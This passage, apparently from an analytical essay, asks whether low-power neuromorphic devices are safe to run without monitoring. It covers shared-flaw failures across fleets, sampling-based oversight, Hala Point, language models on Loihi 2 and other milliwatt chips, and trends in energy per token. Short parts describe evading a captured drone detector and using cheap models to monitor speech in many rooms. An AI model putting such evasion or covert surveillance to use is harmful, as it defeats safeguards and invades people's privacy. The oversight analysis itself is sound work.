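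Take 10,000 units, each with a 1-in-10,000 chance of failing on a given day, and assume for simplicity that a failure lasts one day. If the failures are independent, the probability of exactly k failures in a day is very nearly

P(k) = e^(−1) / k!

which gives an average of one failure a day. Now suppose instead that one shared flaw causes every failure, so that either all the units fail or none does:

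| | Independent failures | One shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Average failures per day | 1 | 1 |
| Days with no failure | 37% | 99.99% |
| Days with one to nine failures | 63% | none |
| Days with ten or more failures | about 1 in 9 million | 1 in 10,000 (all units fail) |

If the units failed independently, ten or more would fail on the same day about once in 25,000 years. The shared flaw makes all 10,000 fail together about once in 27 years.

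The two fleets would do equal harm in the long run if each failed unit did the same damage however many others failed. But owners often install backup units. Suppose the 10,000 units are crack sensors on 5,000 bridges, two on each. With independent failures, a given bridge has a 1 in 100 million chance of losing both sensors on any one day, so this happens to one of the 5,000 bridges about once in 55 years. With the shared flaw, all 5,000 bridges lose both sensors together on 1 day in 10,000. Rausand and Lundteigen, in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)*, give this loss of redundancy as the reason shared causes matter.

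Real fleets lie somewhere between these extremes. In the beta-factor model, a standard tool of reliability engineers, a fraction β of each unit's failures has a shared cause. If p is the daily chance that one unit fails, the chance that both sensors on a bridge fail is about

β × p + ((1 − β) × p)²

With β at only 1 percent, this comes to about 1 in a million, 100 times the figure for independent failures. Nearly all of that risk comes from the rare shared cause, because the second term is squared and therefore tiny.

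A shared flaw also makes a good safety record much less reassuring. A fleet with independent failures would have about 1,800 of them in five years, so five years without one would be excellent evidence that the units are better than assumed. The fleet with the shared flaw has an 83 percent chance of going five years without a failure. For this flaw, 50,000 unit-years of trouble-free operation provide only as much evidence as five years of operating a single unit.

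### What a monitored sample can reveal

In the earlier example of the heating pumps, 100 monitored sensors were enough to warn of a hard winter. Monitoring a sample works if the flaw shows up in it while there is still time to protect the other units.

Suppose a faulty seal lets in moisture and destroys 1 percent of a fleet of 10,000 units each month. If n units are monitored, the chance that at least one of them fails this way in a given month is 1 − 0.99ⁿ. For 100 monitored units, the chance is 63 percent in one month and 95 percent over three months, by which time the flaw has destroyed only about 300 units in the whole fleet. The chance does not depend on the fleet's size, so a sample of 100 would work equally well for a million units, provided that it covers the same range of places and production batches as the fleet.

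A small sample makes it hard to tell a flaw from bad luck. At the failure rate assumed above, 100 units have about one ordinary failure every three months, so a single failure reveals little about its cause until somebody opens the unit. With 1,000 monitored units, the operator would expect three failures a month without the faulty seal and 13 with it.

Monitoring a sample of machines gives no useful warning when a flaw affects all of them at once. On 31 December 2008, Microsoft's 30-gigabyte Zune music players froze around the world because their clock software could not handle the last day of a leap year. The players did not need a network connection to fail together, and a monitored sample would have frozen with the rest. A tester could have found the flaw months earlier by setting one player's clock forward. Operators can look for other such flaws by keeping a few units with older batteries,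 colder surroundings or later clock dates than the rest of the fleet.

Software updates can follow this principle too, if the operator sends them to a few units first. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to its customers all at once, and about 8.5 million Windows computers crashed. The company has since released such updates in stages. The flaw spread through the link used for updates. A fleet without a link can receive neither a faulty update nor the repair.

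On-chip learning also undermines sampling. As long as all units have the same weights, an engineer can study one in a laboratory and learn how the others will classify the same signal. Once the chips change their own weights, the units gradually diverge. If 100 randomly chosen units all work properly, the operator can conclude, at 95 percent confidence, only that less than about 3 percent of the fleet is malfunctioning. In a fleet of 10,000, that could still be almost 300 units. Units with different weights are less likely to make the same mistake on the same day, but they still share a learning rule, so all of them could learn the same error during a long dry summer.

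Members of a swarm can also keep track of each other. *Decentralised Drone Swarm Formation under Silent Failures* (2026) simulates up to 300 drones, each of which claims its place with a marker that fades unless the drone renews it. When a drone crashes, its marker fades, so the others can detect the loss. This method detects the loss of individual drones but not a flaw that neighbouring drones share.

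Local guards have the same limitation. *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification* (2026) reports 140 outdoor flights, six of them with a swarm of eight drones, to develop a collision check that runs without a central computer. The team found that the check's success depended critically on how well its assumptions fitted the real system. If every drone runs the same check, a wrong assumption affects the whole swarm.

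### Weak, scattered and easily lost

A defender of unmonitored operation can reply that each scattered unit is weak and expendable. Owners of cheap sensors expect to lose some to floods, cattle and flat batteries, so they install extras. This is a good reply when failures are independent. At the rate assumed above, a fleet of 10,000 units has 365 failures a year, and it can tolerate them if the units' coverage overlaps. The units also communicate too little for anybody to easily combine them into one powerful machine.

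Low capability does not make the loss of monitoring unimportant when many weak units act on the same thing at the same time. German rooftop solar panels could have destabilized the European grid this way. German rules required a panel's inverter, the device that feeds its power into the grid, to disconnect as soon as the grid's frequency rose above 50.2 hertz, slightly more than the normal 50. The rule was sensible while few roofs had panels, but by about 2011 it could have cut off several gigawatts in an instant. The grid was designed to withstand a sudden loss of 3 gigawatts. A 2012 ordinance required about 315,000 of the larger systems to be refitted so that they would no longer all disconnect at the same frequency.

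Each of these inverters handled a tiny part of the grid's power and worked as designed, so monitoring them individually would not have revealed the danger. To see it, engineers had to know how many inverters there were and which rule they followed. For a fleet of small devices, a register of models, software versions and locations can provide that information without any radio link.

Easily lost units also create a security problem, because somebody may find one. An attacker who picks up one of the Swedish drone detectors can fly different drones over it at home until one fails to set off the detector, then send that drone over the rest of the row. An operator who noticed the missing unit in time could change the weights in the others.

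## Hala Point, a neuromorphic system with a billion neurons

Ten thousand Speck chips scattered across a landscape cannot act as one network, because their radios are too slow. Intel avoided that problem in Hala Point by putting 1,152 Loihi 2 chips, successors to the Loihi chips on the Delft drone, in a single box, where together they can exchange 5 terabytes of data a second. According to Intel (2024), the system holds up to 1.15 billion neurons and 128 billion synapses (connections between neurons), draws at most 2,600 watts and is the size of a microwave oven. It was delivered to Sandia National Laboratories, a US nuclear weapons laboratory, on 1 February 2024, according to Sandia Lab News' *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia* (2024).

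Hala Point is an obvious objection to the low-capability argument because it shows that neuromorphic systems can be large. The strength of the objection depends on what the machine can do, and neuron count is a poor measure of that.

### Neurons per watt

Intel announced Hala Point's predecessor, Pohoiki Springs, in 2020. It had 768 first-generation Loihi chips and 100 million neurons in a chassis the size of five standard servers, and it drew under 500 watts. Sandia National Laboratories' own Pohoiki Springs had only 50 million neurons, according to the lab's *1.15 billion artificial neurons arrive at Sandia*.

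Hala Point is no longer the largest neuromorphic system. In August 2025 Zhejiang University in China unveiled Darwin Monkey, also known as Wukong, with more than two billion neurons. insideHPC's *Chinese Researchers Unveil ‘Brain-Like’ Computer with 2 Billion Pulsed Neurons* (2025) reports that it has 960 chips and over 100 billion synapses, and typically draws about 2,000 watts.

| | Pohoiki Springs | Hala Point | Darwin Monkey |
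|---|---|---|---|
| Year | 2020 | 2024 | 2025 |
| Neurons | 100 million | 1.15 billion | over 2 billion |
| Power | under 500 W | at most 2,600 W | about 2,000 W |
| Neurons per watt | over 200,000 | about 440,000 | about 1 million |

Intel's power figures are upper limits and the Chinese one is a typical value, so the last row is only a rough comparison. Neurons per watt roughly doubled in the four years between Intel's two machines.

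Small chips do much better by this measure. Speck has 328,000 neurons and drew 7.13 milliwatts in the Swedish detector when a drone was in view, which comes to about 46 million neurons per watt. But a Speck neuron only adds up its inputs and fires, whereas a Loihi 2 neuron can run a short program of its own.

A neuron count can also be little more than a convention. Sandia has a second large system, built from SpiNNaker2 chips. Sandia News' *Advancing neuromorphic computing at the Neural Exploration and Research Lab* gives its size as 24 boards of 48 chips, with room for 175 million neurons. Vineyard's *Large-Scale Neuromorphic Computing at Sandia National Labs* (2024) lists 152 small processor cores per chip, so that is almost exactly 1,000 neurons per core. These neurons are software, so a researcher who wants more detailed ones will fit fewer on each core.

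A larger Intel system may follow, but reports of a new chip are unconfirmed. TokenRing's *The Brain-Like Revolution* (2026), a syndicated article from January, reported that Intel had unveiled a third-generation chip, Loihi 3. Less than three weeks later, TokenRing's *The Brain-Scale Revolution* (2026) described the chip as still in development. In July 2026, Intel's *Neuromorphic Computing and Engineering, Next Wave of AI Capabilities* listed Loihi 2 and Hala Point but not Loihi 3.

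### A fly's brain on twelve chips

The best-known experiment on Loihi 2 is a simulation of a fruit fly's whole brain, which Wang, Theilman and colleagues (2025) describe in *Neuromorphic Simulation of Drosophila Melanogaster Brain Connectome on Loihi 2*. They started from a complete wiring diagram of about 140,000 neurons and 50 million synapses. They then merged synapses that joined the same two neurons, which left about 15 million connections.

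A Loihi 2 chip nominally holds a million neurons, so the fly's brain should have taken up about a seventh of one chip, but its connections were hard to fit. Each of the chip's roughly 120 cores has only 128 kilobytes of memory for connections, and some neurons in the fly have more than 10,000 inputs. Wang and colleagues noticed that many inputs to the same neuron have the same weight and can therefore share a single memory entry. This reduced the maximum number of entries per neuron from 10,356 to 165, and the brain fitted on 12 chips, with about 11,500 neurons on each. The method relies on fixed weights, because if the network learned, inputs that shared an entry would develop different weights and need separate entries.

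To check the simulation, the team stimulated about 20 neurons that respond to sugar and measured how often each neuron in the brain fired. The rates largely matched those from Brian 2, a conventional simulation program, and the remaining differences came from simplifications the team made to fit the model on the chips. Brian 2 took about 4.4 seconds to simulate one second of the fly's brain activity, while Loihi 2 took 0.054 seconds.

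But in that test only about 0.3 percent of the neurons were active, which is ideal for a chip that computes when spikes arrive. When the team made every neuron fire 40 times a second, Loihi 2 was only 2.4 times as fast as Brian 2. A simulation of this size also doesn't require neuromorphic hardware. *FPGAFly* (2026) describes a simulation of a fly's wiring diagram, with 166,700 neurons, on one FPGA, a general-purpose chip whose circuits the user can reconfigure.

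The simulated brain has no body and does not learn. The sugar test shows only that activity spreads through it much as in another simulation, not that it can find food or escape a hand.

### Solving equations with spikes

Sandia's researchers also want to use neuromorphic machines for physics. To calculate how heat or stress spreads through an object, engineers divide it into a mesh and solve a large system of equations, with at least one unknown for each mesh point. In *Solving Sparse Finite Element Problems on Neuromorphic Hardware*, Theilman and Aimone (2025) gave each mesh point a group of 8 or 16 spiking neurons. Half the neurons raise the point's value when they fire, and the other half lower it. The weights between groups come directly from the equations, so the network needs no training. Its activity settles into a pattern that represents the solution.

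On test problems with up to 967 mesh points, one Loihi 2 chip's solutions differed from the conventional ones by about 4 percent on average and 8 percent at most. Theilman and Aimone attribute the errors to the chip's low-precision arithmetic, because the same network was much more accurate when they simulated it on an ordinary processor. The fastest conventional method they considered was 10 to 20 times faster than Loihi 2, although they estimated that the chip used significantly less energy. In another test, they spread a mesh of 10,123 points over 32 chips.

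Sandia National Laboratories' *Nature-inspired computers are shockingly good at math* suggests that this work could lead to the first neuromorphic supercomputer, which might simulate nuclear weapons with far less energy. That is still a hope, and 2024 slides by Vineyard, who leads the Hala Point team, showed how far there was to go. A neuromorphic chip had simulated the random movement of thousands of particles over hundreds of time steps, while a conventional simulation of gas around the Mir space station had followed 1.6 billion particles over 500,000 steps, using 2,048 processor cores.

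Nobody seems to have published a practical result that uses all of Hala Point. The fly simulation used 12 chips, about 1 percent of Hala Point's total, and Wang and colleagues' paper shows a photograph of a separate 32-chip system. Apart from language models, work from 2026 is smaller still. *Convolutional Sparse Coding via the Locally Competitive Algorithm on Loihi 2* (2026) processes images on one chip. *Small-scale neural simulation of Caenorhabditis elegans on Loihi-2 using NeuroML2Loihi* (2026) simulates a worm's 302-neuron nervous system on one chip and describes the fly simulation as a "notable large-scale" deployment.

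Intel tested a bigger network on Hala Point to measure speed and energy use. The network had 14,784 layers of 2,048 neurons, or about 30 million neurons in all. But the input was random noise, so the test provides no evidence that the network could recognise anything.

Intel's headline speed of 20 quadrillion operations a second also needs some care. It is about 50 times the 380 trillion synapses a second that Intel says the machine can process. The headline figure most likely includes operations the machine skips because a weight is zero or a neuron is silent.

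### What the comparison with an owl leaves out

Intel says that Hala Point can hold roughly as many neurons as an owl's brain or the cortex of a capuchin monkey, but that the system is not intended for modelling brains. An owl can catch a mouse in the dark because evolution and experience have shaped the connections between its neurons. Hala Point's neurons have no useful connections until somebody programs them, and when the machine arrived, Vineyard's group was still developing algorithms for a system of that size.

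Hala Point also has few synapses per neuron, with 128 billion in total and about 111 per neuron on average. Wang and colleagues put the human brain at around 10¹⁵ synapses, and Sandia's Brad Aimone puts it at around 80 billion neurons, which makes about 12,500 synapses per neuron. At that ratio, Hala Point would have enough synapses for only about 10 million neurons.

The fly experiment leads to a similar number. At 11,500 neurons per chip, all 1,152 chips would hold about 13 million neurons. Even the smallest mammals have tens of millions, according to Aimone. Better software might fit in more, since the fly network filled only 56 percent of the memory in the cores it used. But a network wired like a real brain would still be much smaller than the advertised billion neurons.

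Ability does not follow directly from size. Intel said in its 2020 announcement that many insects can track objects, navigate and avoid obstacles with well under a million neurons. By that count, a single Loihi 2 chip has enough neurons for an insect's brain, but no one has programmed one to do everything an insect does. Aimone argues that in both brains and AI "bigger is far better". Recent AI models are good evidence for this, but they also needed enormous amounts of training, which adding neurons to a chip does not provide.

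The claims about Darwin Monkey raise the same problem. According to Science and Technology Daily, a Chinese newspaper, the machine can simulate animal brains ranging from a worm's to a macaque's. Nobody has a complete wiring diagram of a macaque's brain, so a simulation can match its number of neurons, but the designers have to guess most of the connections. The newspaper also reports that the machine runs a brain-like version of DeepSeek, a Chinese language model, to solve logic and mathematics problems. Solving such problems would be much better evidence of ability than a neuron count, but the newspaper gives no test scores.

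### Which premise Hala Point weakens

The first premise of the low-capability argument is that power limits the size of the network a device can run. Hala Point weakens this premise as a claim about neuromorphic systems in general, because some of them have plenty of power, but it hardly weakens it for milliwatt systems. At full load, Hala Point draws about 2.3 watts per chip, over 300 times what the Swedish detector draws with a drone in view, and the detector's battery could power the whole machine for only 51 seconds.

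More efficient chips will gradually raise the limit for small devices. To run 1.15 billion neurons on 10 milliwatts, a chip would have to be 260,000 times as efficient as Hala Point, or 2,500 times as efficient as Speck. If efficiency kept doubling about every three and a half years, as it did between Intel's two machines, reaching that level from Hala Point's would take roughly 60 years. But two machines are too few to establish a trend, and a new kind of memory could make efficiency improve faster.

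Hala Point is not evidence against the second premise, that size limits capability, because that premise treats size as an upper limit, and a huge network that has not yet done much is consistent with it. Nor is it evidence against the third premise, that serious harm needs capability. The Loihi 2 experiments described here produce numbers that a researcher can check against a conventional simulation, and none of them has as much authority as the Delft drone's 36-weight controller.

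Hala Point is also easy to monitor. A 100-milliwatt transmitter would increase its power use by less than 0.005%, and a machine in a laboratory can use a network cable instead. *Neuromorphic Nearest-Neighbor Search Using Intel's Pohoiki Springs* (2020) describes how conventional processors handled all data entering and leaving that system's chips, and another conventional computer controlled the whole machine. An operator can log the traffic or stop the machine at those points.

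Observing the neurons themselves is harder. In the fly experiment, each chip had 992 spike counters for about 11,500 neurons. The team found a way to share the counters, but recording slowed the simulation so much that they turned it off when measuring speed. A laboratory may therefore choose to record only part of the network's activity, even if it has a perfect link to its machine.

Systems between these two extremes are more worrying. At Hala Point's rate, the 12 chips for the fly's brain would draw about 27 watts. The Delft drone needs 277 watts to hover, so its battery could also supply those chips, which would shorten its six-minute flight by about half a minute (ignoring the weight of the boards). Intel already makes a stackable board with eight Loihi 2 chips, which it says makes AI models with up to a billion parameters possible. A vehicle or robot with a few such boards could work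 out of contact and run a far larger network than any milliwatt system could. Its owner would have to show by testing that the network was harmless, because the low power of other neuromorphic systems would not be evidence about this one.

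## Language models on neuromorphic chips

Hala Point can hold a billion neurons, but no published experiment has given it anything like general ability. Language models are a better test of how much ability neuromorphic hardware can support, because one model can translate, write software and answer questions on most subjects. The low-capability argument depends on the assumption that a milliwatt power budget keeps such models out of small devices. By the earlier estimate, a conventional chip running on 10 milliwatts would take about 16 seconds to generate each token (a word or part of a word) with a billion-parameter model.

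*Neuromorphic Principles for Efficient Large Language Models on Intel Loihi 2* (Abreu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) adapts a model with 370 million parameters to the chip used in Hala Point. The paper describes this as the first demonstration of a modern language-model architecture on neuromorphic hardware.

### Adding instead of multiplying

A language model spends most of its effort multiplying long lists of numbers by weights. In the model that Abreu and colleagues chose, each of these weights is −1, 0 or +1, apart from a scale factor that a whole layer can share. Engineers call such weights ternary. If a neuron has the inputs 3, 5, 2 and 4 and the weights +1, −1, 0 and +1, it computes

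3 − 5 + 4 = 2

If the ternary weights are 1, −1, 0 and 1, the chip adds the first and last inputs, subtracts the second and skips the third, so it never has to multiply. A spiking neuron also avoids multiplication, but it does so by keeping its inputs simple, and its weights can take any value. Each ternary weight fits into 2 bits instead of the usual 16, so the chip stores and moves only an eighth as much weight data.

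Most language models are transformers, which look back over all the earlier tokens whenever they write a new one. They therefore need more memory and energy as the text grows. The model on Loihi 2 instead keeps a running summary of fixed size:

h(t) = f(t) × h(t−1) + (1 − f(t)) × c(t)

Here h(t) is the summary after token t, c(t) is the new content, and f(t) is the share of the old summary that the model keeps. f acts like β, the leak in a spiking neuron, but the model computes a new f for every token. This step still needs a few multiplications, but the energy per token is the same after 500 tokens as after 16,000.

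### Twenty-four chips and 17 watts

The model consists of 24 blocks, and each block fills one chip. Abreu and colleagues first ran a single block and estimated from it that the whole model would generate 71.3 tokens a second at 59 millijoules per token. They then ran all 24 blocks on 24 chips and measured 41.5 tokens a second at 405 millijoules per token, almost seven times the estimated energy. The estimate had not included the traffic between chips. The team expects further optimisation to bring the energy per token down towards 59 millijoules.

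Even the measured figure is incomplete, because the layers that turn tokens into numbers and back were not on the chips. The output layer alone would take up seven more chips.

The model uses much less energy per token to process input than to generate text. During generation it has to finish one token before starting the next, so only one chip works at a time while the other 23 draw idle power. Input text is available all at once, so the chips can work on different tokens at the same time, like stations on an assembly line. The system processed input at 6,632 tokens a second, using 3.7 millijoules per token.

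Qwen2, a conventional model with 500 million parameters, generated about 13 to 15 tokens a second on a small Nvidia Jetson computer and used 785 to 1,200 millijoules per token. Loihi 2 was therefore about three times as fast and used roughly half the energy. But Qwen2 ran with 16-bit numbers, and a compressed version would probably have done better.

Qwen2 was also more capable, averaging 51.1 percent on six multiple-choice tests of knowledge and common sense, compared with 39.6 percent for the ternary model. Random guessing would score about 33 percent, and the ternary model did no better than guessing on two of the six tests. The team ran these tests on a GPU and checked only that the chip's output closely matched a simulation. Abreu and colleagues expect that the older models in their comparison could reach similar scores with Qwen's training procedure, so better training might close much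 of the gap.

### What 10 milliwatts would allow

Generating 41.5 tokens a second at 0.405 joules each takes about 17 watts. On an average of 10 milliwatts, the same system could generate one token every 40 seconds, or about 2,100 a day. To run at full speed on 10 milliwatts, it would have to use about 1,700 times less energy per token, or halve it nearly 11 times.

Some of that reduction may come from software. Richter, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Event-Driven Language Models with Sparse Neural Activity for Neuromorphic Hardware*, trained the same model to set small values inside the network to zero, because Loihi 2 can skip zeros. This raised the share of operations saved from only about 10 percent to 76 percent, while the model's average on four tests fell only from 41.9 to 39.7 percent. Richter and colleagues project that the new version would write 224 tokens a second at 75 millijoules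 each, but they calculated this from the earlier measurements and did not run the new version on the chip.

| Loihi 2 system | Energy per token | Time per token at 10 mW |
|---|---|---|
| Writing, measured on 24 chips | 405 mJ | 40 s |
| Writing, sparser model, projected | 75 mJ | 7.5 s |
| Writing, estimated from one chip | 59 mJ | 6 s |
| Reading, measured on 24 chips | 3.7 mJ | 0.4 s |

These times assume that the device can switch its chips off and save up energy between bursts. A battery can easily supply 17 watts for a few seconds. A 100-token answer would take 2.4 seconds to write and use a little over an hour's worth of a 10-milliwatt budget, not counting the energy to reload the weights.

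The figure for reading is more worrying than those for writing. People speak at roughly three tokens a second, so a model reading a transcript of nonstop conversation would need only about 12 milliwatts on average. A separate system would have to transcribe the speech, and a model this weak would make many mistakes. But someone who wanted to listen for certain topics in many rooms at once might accept the mistakes, and the model would have to write only a word or two for each match.

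Harder tasks require models to generate far more tokens. Yang and Armour (2026), in *Measuring the Inference Energy Efficiency of Open-Weight LLMs*, tested 86 models on problems from AIME, an American mathematics competition, and let them generate up to 32,000 tokens. At 40 seconds per token, 32,000 tokens would take 15 days. Among the models that scored above 80 percent, a correct answer took between 1.5 and 50 watt-hours of GPU energy. A device running on 10 milliwatts would take six days to use even 1.5 watt-hours, and the GPUs saved energy by processing many requests together. Present power limits therefore keep this kind of reasoning out of milliwatt devices.

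### NorthPole is efficient but does not spike

IBM's NorthPole chip seems to have closed much of the gap. *A Scalable NorthPole System with End-to-End Vertical Integration* (DeBole, Appuswamy and colleagues, 2025) reports that a server with 16 NorthPole cards ran a 3-billion-parameter model at 28,356 tokens a second while the cards drew 672 watts. That is 24 millijoules per token, about a seventeenth of the Loihi 2 figure, for a model eight times as large.

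The 672 watts cover only the cards. A rack of 18 such servers draws 30 kilowatts, or about 59 millijoules per token if every server generates tokens at the same speed. The published efficiency also depends on many people using the server at once. With 28 users, each card can work on a different person's token. A single user would get about 1,000 tokens a second, and most of the cards would be idle at any moment. If the cards still drew 672 watts, each token would take 0.66 joules, more than on Loihi 2. The true figure is lower because idle cards presumably draw less, but a device working alone in the field could not match the published efficiency.

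Nothing in DeBole and colleagues' description of NorthPole suggests that it spikes or waits for events, although it often appears in lists of neuromorphic chips. Its 256 cores do ordinary arithmetic on 8-, 4- or 2-bit integers, though one catalogue page, neural-loop's *NorthPole*, gives "256 cores" as its number of neurons. It resembles neuromorphic hardware in that it keeps all the weights in memory beside the cores. The confusion may come from IBM's earlier chip TrueNorth, which had a million spiking neurons and drew about 70 milliwatts.

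The label matters because Kashif and colleagues cite NorthPole's efficiency to argue that legal thresholds based on the amount of computation can miss powerful event-driven AI systems. The argument may be right about chips such as Loihi 2, but NorthPole is poor evidence for it. IBM counts NorthPole's operations like those of any other accelerator, and gives 115 quadrillion 4-bit operations a second for a full rack. The thresholds Kashif and colleagues discuss also concern the computation used to train a model, and NorthPole only runs models that are already trained.

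### Spiking models that run on GPUs

Some much larger language models are spiking networks, but they don't seem to run on neuromorphic chips. *SpikingBrain* (2025) describes a 7-billion-parameter model trained on a cluster of GPUs from the Chinese company MetaX, and a second version with 76 billion parameters. *SpikingBrain2.0* (2026), on the successor model, reports a "theoretical" energy reduction of more than 40 times for the original 7-billion-parameter model. The comparison is with 16-bit multiplication, so it does not show how much power a device running the model would draw.

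Developers can also convert an existing model into a spiking one. *Matterhorn* (2026) converts Meta's LLaMA models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. The method represents each number by the time at which a neuron fires. Because zero is the most common number, the neuron stays silent for it, which removes 16 to 17 percent of the spikes. The converted models predict text exactly as well as the 4-bit models they came from. *Spike-driven Large Language Model* (2026) reports that its spiking versions of LLaMA use a seventh of the energy of an earlier spiking method. This figure does not compare them with ordinary models.

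As late as August 2026, Richter and colleagues called the ternary model "the only billion-parameter language model deployed on neuromorphic hardware", and the version that Abreu and colleagues measured on Loihi 2 had only 370 million parameters. The exact conversions matter more to the low-capability argument, because they show that a spiking network can do whatever the original model could. Using a spiking network is therefore no evidence that a system is harmless, and any protection has to come from limits on power and memory.

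### Language chips that draw milliwatts

Two chips from South Korea already run language models on milliwatts of power. *A Low-power Large-Language-Model Processor* (Kim, Kim and colleagues, 2024) describes one that combines spiking and ordinary arithmetic. It uses spikes where the numbers are small, because small numbers produce few spikes, and multiplication where they are large. At its lowest setting it draws 47.5 milliwatts. Running GPT-2, a 2019 language model, it used 18.1 microjoules per token including external memory, about 22,000 times less than Loihi 2.

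That figure is for 1,024 tokens, which the chip probably processed in parallel, so it could fetch each weight once and use it for all of them. To generate text, it would have to fetch the weights again for every token. In the worst case, each generated token would take 1,024 times as much energy as a token processed in parallel, or about 19 millijoules, and a 10-milliwatt budget would allow one token every two seconds.

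The other chip, Slim-Llama, does not use spikes. Kim, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *A 4.69mW LLM Processor with Binary/Ternary Weights for Billion-Parameter Llama Model*, built it for models with one-bit or ternary weights. According to TechRadar's *Slim-Llama is an LLM ASIC processor that can tackle 3-bllion parameters*, it handles up to 3 billion parameters and draws between 4.69 and 82 milliwatts, depending on its speed. But the chip has only 500 kilobytes of memory, and 3 billion ternary weights take up about 750 megabytes, so the weights have to come from external memory. By the 2014 energy figures used earlier, fetching them once takes 0.12 to 0.24 joules. If power were limited to 10 milliwatts, fetching alone would take 12 to 24 seconds per token. Newer memory chips should need less energy.

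Ordinary hardware may even use less energy per token than neuromorphic hardware. One FPGA design reportedly runs a 370-million-parameter ternary model from on-chip memory at about 2.2 millijoules per token, less than a hundredth of the 405 millijoules measured on Loihi 2. The whole system draws about 36 watts, far above a milliwatt budget, but it shows that the Loihi 2 figure is far above the physical minimum. A microcontroller-class chip can already generate simple children's stories at 0.49 millijoules per token, so 10 milliwatts could sustain 20 tokens a second if idle power were negligible. A milliwatt budget is therefore enough for fluent sentences, but not yet for broad knowledge or long reasoning.

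### How fast energy per token is falling

Measurements of the trend disagree, partly because energy per token depends on how a system is used. *The Token-Energy Law of LLM Decode* (2026) relates it to the time that each token takes and the amount of data that the hardware has to read. With the quantities defined there, the data per token come to roughly

M / B + K × L

M is the size of the weights in bytes, B is the number of tokens the system generates in one pass, K is the size of the stored data for each earlier token, and L is the number of earlier tokens. A data centre that serves many users at once has a large B, so each read of the weights produces tokens for many users. A lone device has a B of 1 and must read all the weights for every token.

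*The Compression Paradox in LLM Inference* (2026) cites figures of 3–4 joules per token for a 65-billion-parameter model on Nvidia's V100 and 0.39 joules for a 70-billion-parameter model on the H100. These GPUs came out in 2017 and 2022, so the energy per token halved about every 18 months. *Position* (2026) gathers similar figures for models of this size, but warns that they come from systems with different software, workloads and ways of counting energy.

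Saad-Falcon, Narayan and colleagues (2025), in *Intelligence per Watt*, found faster progress. They tested models that can run on a personal computer, giving them one question at a time, which is closer to how a lone device would work. Between 2023 and 2025, correct answers per joule rose 18-fold. Better models contributed a factor of 3.1 and better hardware a factor of 5.9. The hardware gains alone halved the energy needed per correct answer about every nine months, but the machines used to measure them draw far more power than a milliwatt system.

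Choosing a better model and settings can also save energy without a new chip. Yang and Armour found that most of the combinations they tested used more energy than another combination that scored at least as well, typically 2.6 to 4.8 times as much, depending on the hardware. Switching to the better combination cuts energy use by roughly one to two halvings, but a developer can make that switch only once, so the saving is not a trend.

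The next table shows how long it would take to reach two writing speeds on 10 milliwatts, starting from the Loihi 2 figures. The slowest rate of improvement comes from Intel's two large neuromorphic machines, whose neurons per watt doubled in about three and a half years.

| Energy halves every | 405 mJ today, 41.5 tokens/s | 405 mJ today, 5 tokens/s | 75 mJ today, 5 tokens/s |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 months | 8 years | 6 years | 4 years |
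| 18 months | 16 years | 11 years | 8 years |
| 3.5 years | 38 years | 27 years | 18 years |

The range from 4 to 38 years is too wide for a forecast. None of the three rates comes from milliwatt chips, and idle power may fall more slowly than the energy per operation. But the actual times may also be shorter than the table shows, since the FPGA design has almost reached the energy per token needed for 5 tokens a second.

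### A temporary limit

The power ceiling is a temporary protection. It will probably fail first for small models that read text or write short answers, perhaps within a decade. It should last longer for models that reason through difficult problems, because these need more weights and many more tokens. Better chips don't improve a device already in the field, so an operator who installs a sensor today can rely on the limit for the sensor's lifetime. A rule that exempts all milliwatt systems from monitoring would be less safe, because it would later cover much more capable devices. Regulators could instead base the exemption on how large a model a device can run and how fast, and test each new generation of chips.

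Better chips will also change the share of a device's energy that monitoring uses. A token of English text is about four characters long. Sending it takes about 50 millijoules at the highest LoRaWAN figure used for the drone detector, an eighth of what Loihi 2 uses to write it. An operator could therefore receive everything such a slow model writes. If the energy for writing fell 1,700-fold and the radio stayed the same, sending a token would take about 200 times as much energy as writing it, and the device would have enough energy to send only a small sample. A device with a link doesn't need better chips to use a large model, though, because it can send its data to one elsewhere.

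## Small spiking sensors that feed larger AI models

A device too weak to run a language model can still supply one with information. One possible objection to the low-capability argument is therefore that a small network's limits stop mattering once its output drives a larger system. A sensor that only tells drones from birds does little by itself, but if a language model closes a runway because of the sensor's reports, a wrong label can strand thousands of passengers.

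A defender can reply that an operator who cannot monitor the sensor can monitor the larger model instead, because the model usually needs a network link or a substantial power supply. Whether that is enough depends on what passes between the sensor and the model and which of them can act.

### A camera that wakes another camera

Moosmann, Mayer and colleagues (2026), in *An Energy-Proportional Multimodal and Context-Aware Vision IoT Node*, describe a battery-powered device, 5 centimetres long, with two cameras. An event camera stays on all the time in a mode that produces no picture. It divides its view into nine zones and switches a signal wire when the brightness in a zone changes. The rest happens in steps:

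1. The signal wakes a small radio microcontroller, which turns on a stronger processor.
2. The processor takes an ordinary colour picture, about an eighth of a second after it starts up.
3. A conventional neural network with 1 million parameters searches the picture for 80 kinds of object.
4. If it finds one, the radio sends the object's type and position to a relay station. Otherwise the processor switches off again.

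The device draws 0.222 milliwatts while it waits, and a full cycle uses 28.7 millijoules. If something moves in view for 1 percent of the day, the battery lasts three months.

The event camera here uses a simple contrast detector instead of a spiking network, and the network it wakes is tiny compared with a language model. But chip makers advertise the same arrangement for spiking hardware. BrainChip's *Always On* (2026) claims that the company's Akida chip "wakes the system instantly" when a meaningful event occurs and misses no events.

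Moosmann and colleagues measured how often their own wake-up failed. A person walked past the camera ten times at each distance:

| Place | Every pass woke the device up to | Further away |
|---|---|---|
| Indoors, window behind the person | 13 m | 7 of 10 at 15 m |
| Indoor hallway | 7 m | 1 of 10 at 9 m |
| Outdoors, sunny | 3 m | none at 6 m |
| Outdoors, cloudy | 2 m | none at 4 m |

If the small sensor fails to wake the larger network, that network never runs and cannot correct the mistake. On a cloudy day, the device would miss a person walking past 4 metres away even if its larger network were the best vision model available. The objection is therefore only half right, because coupling removes the limit on what a false report can set off, but the whole system still misses whatever the sensor misses.

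### A robot with a planner and a reflex

*NeuroVLA* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) presents a robot in which a large model sends instructions to a small one. The robot has two arms and handles laboratory items such as test tubes. A vision-language model, which takes both pictures and text as input, works out what a spoken or written task requires. It passes lists of numbers called intention tokens to a middle module, which adjusts them using recent readings from the joints and force sensors. A spiking controller turns the result into movements.

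For a single number in the plan, the adjustment is

adjusted plan = (1 + γ) × g × plan + β

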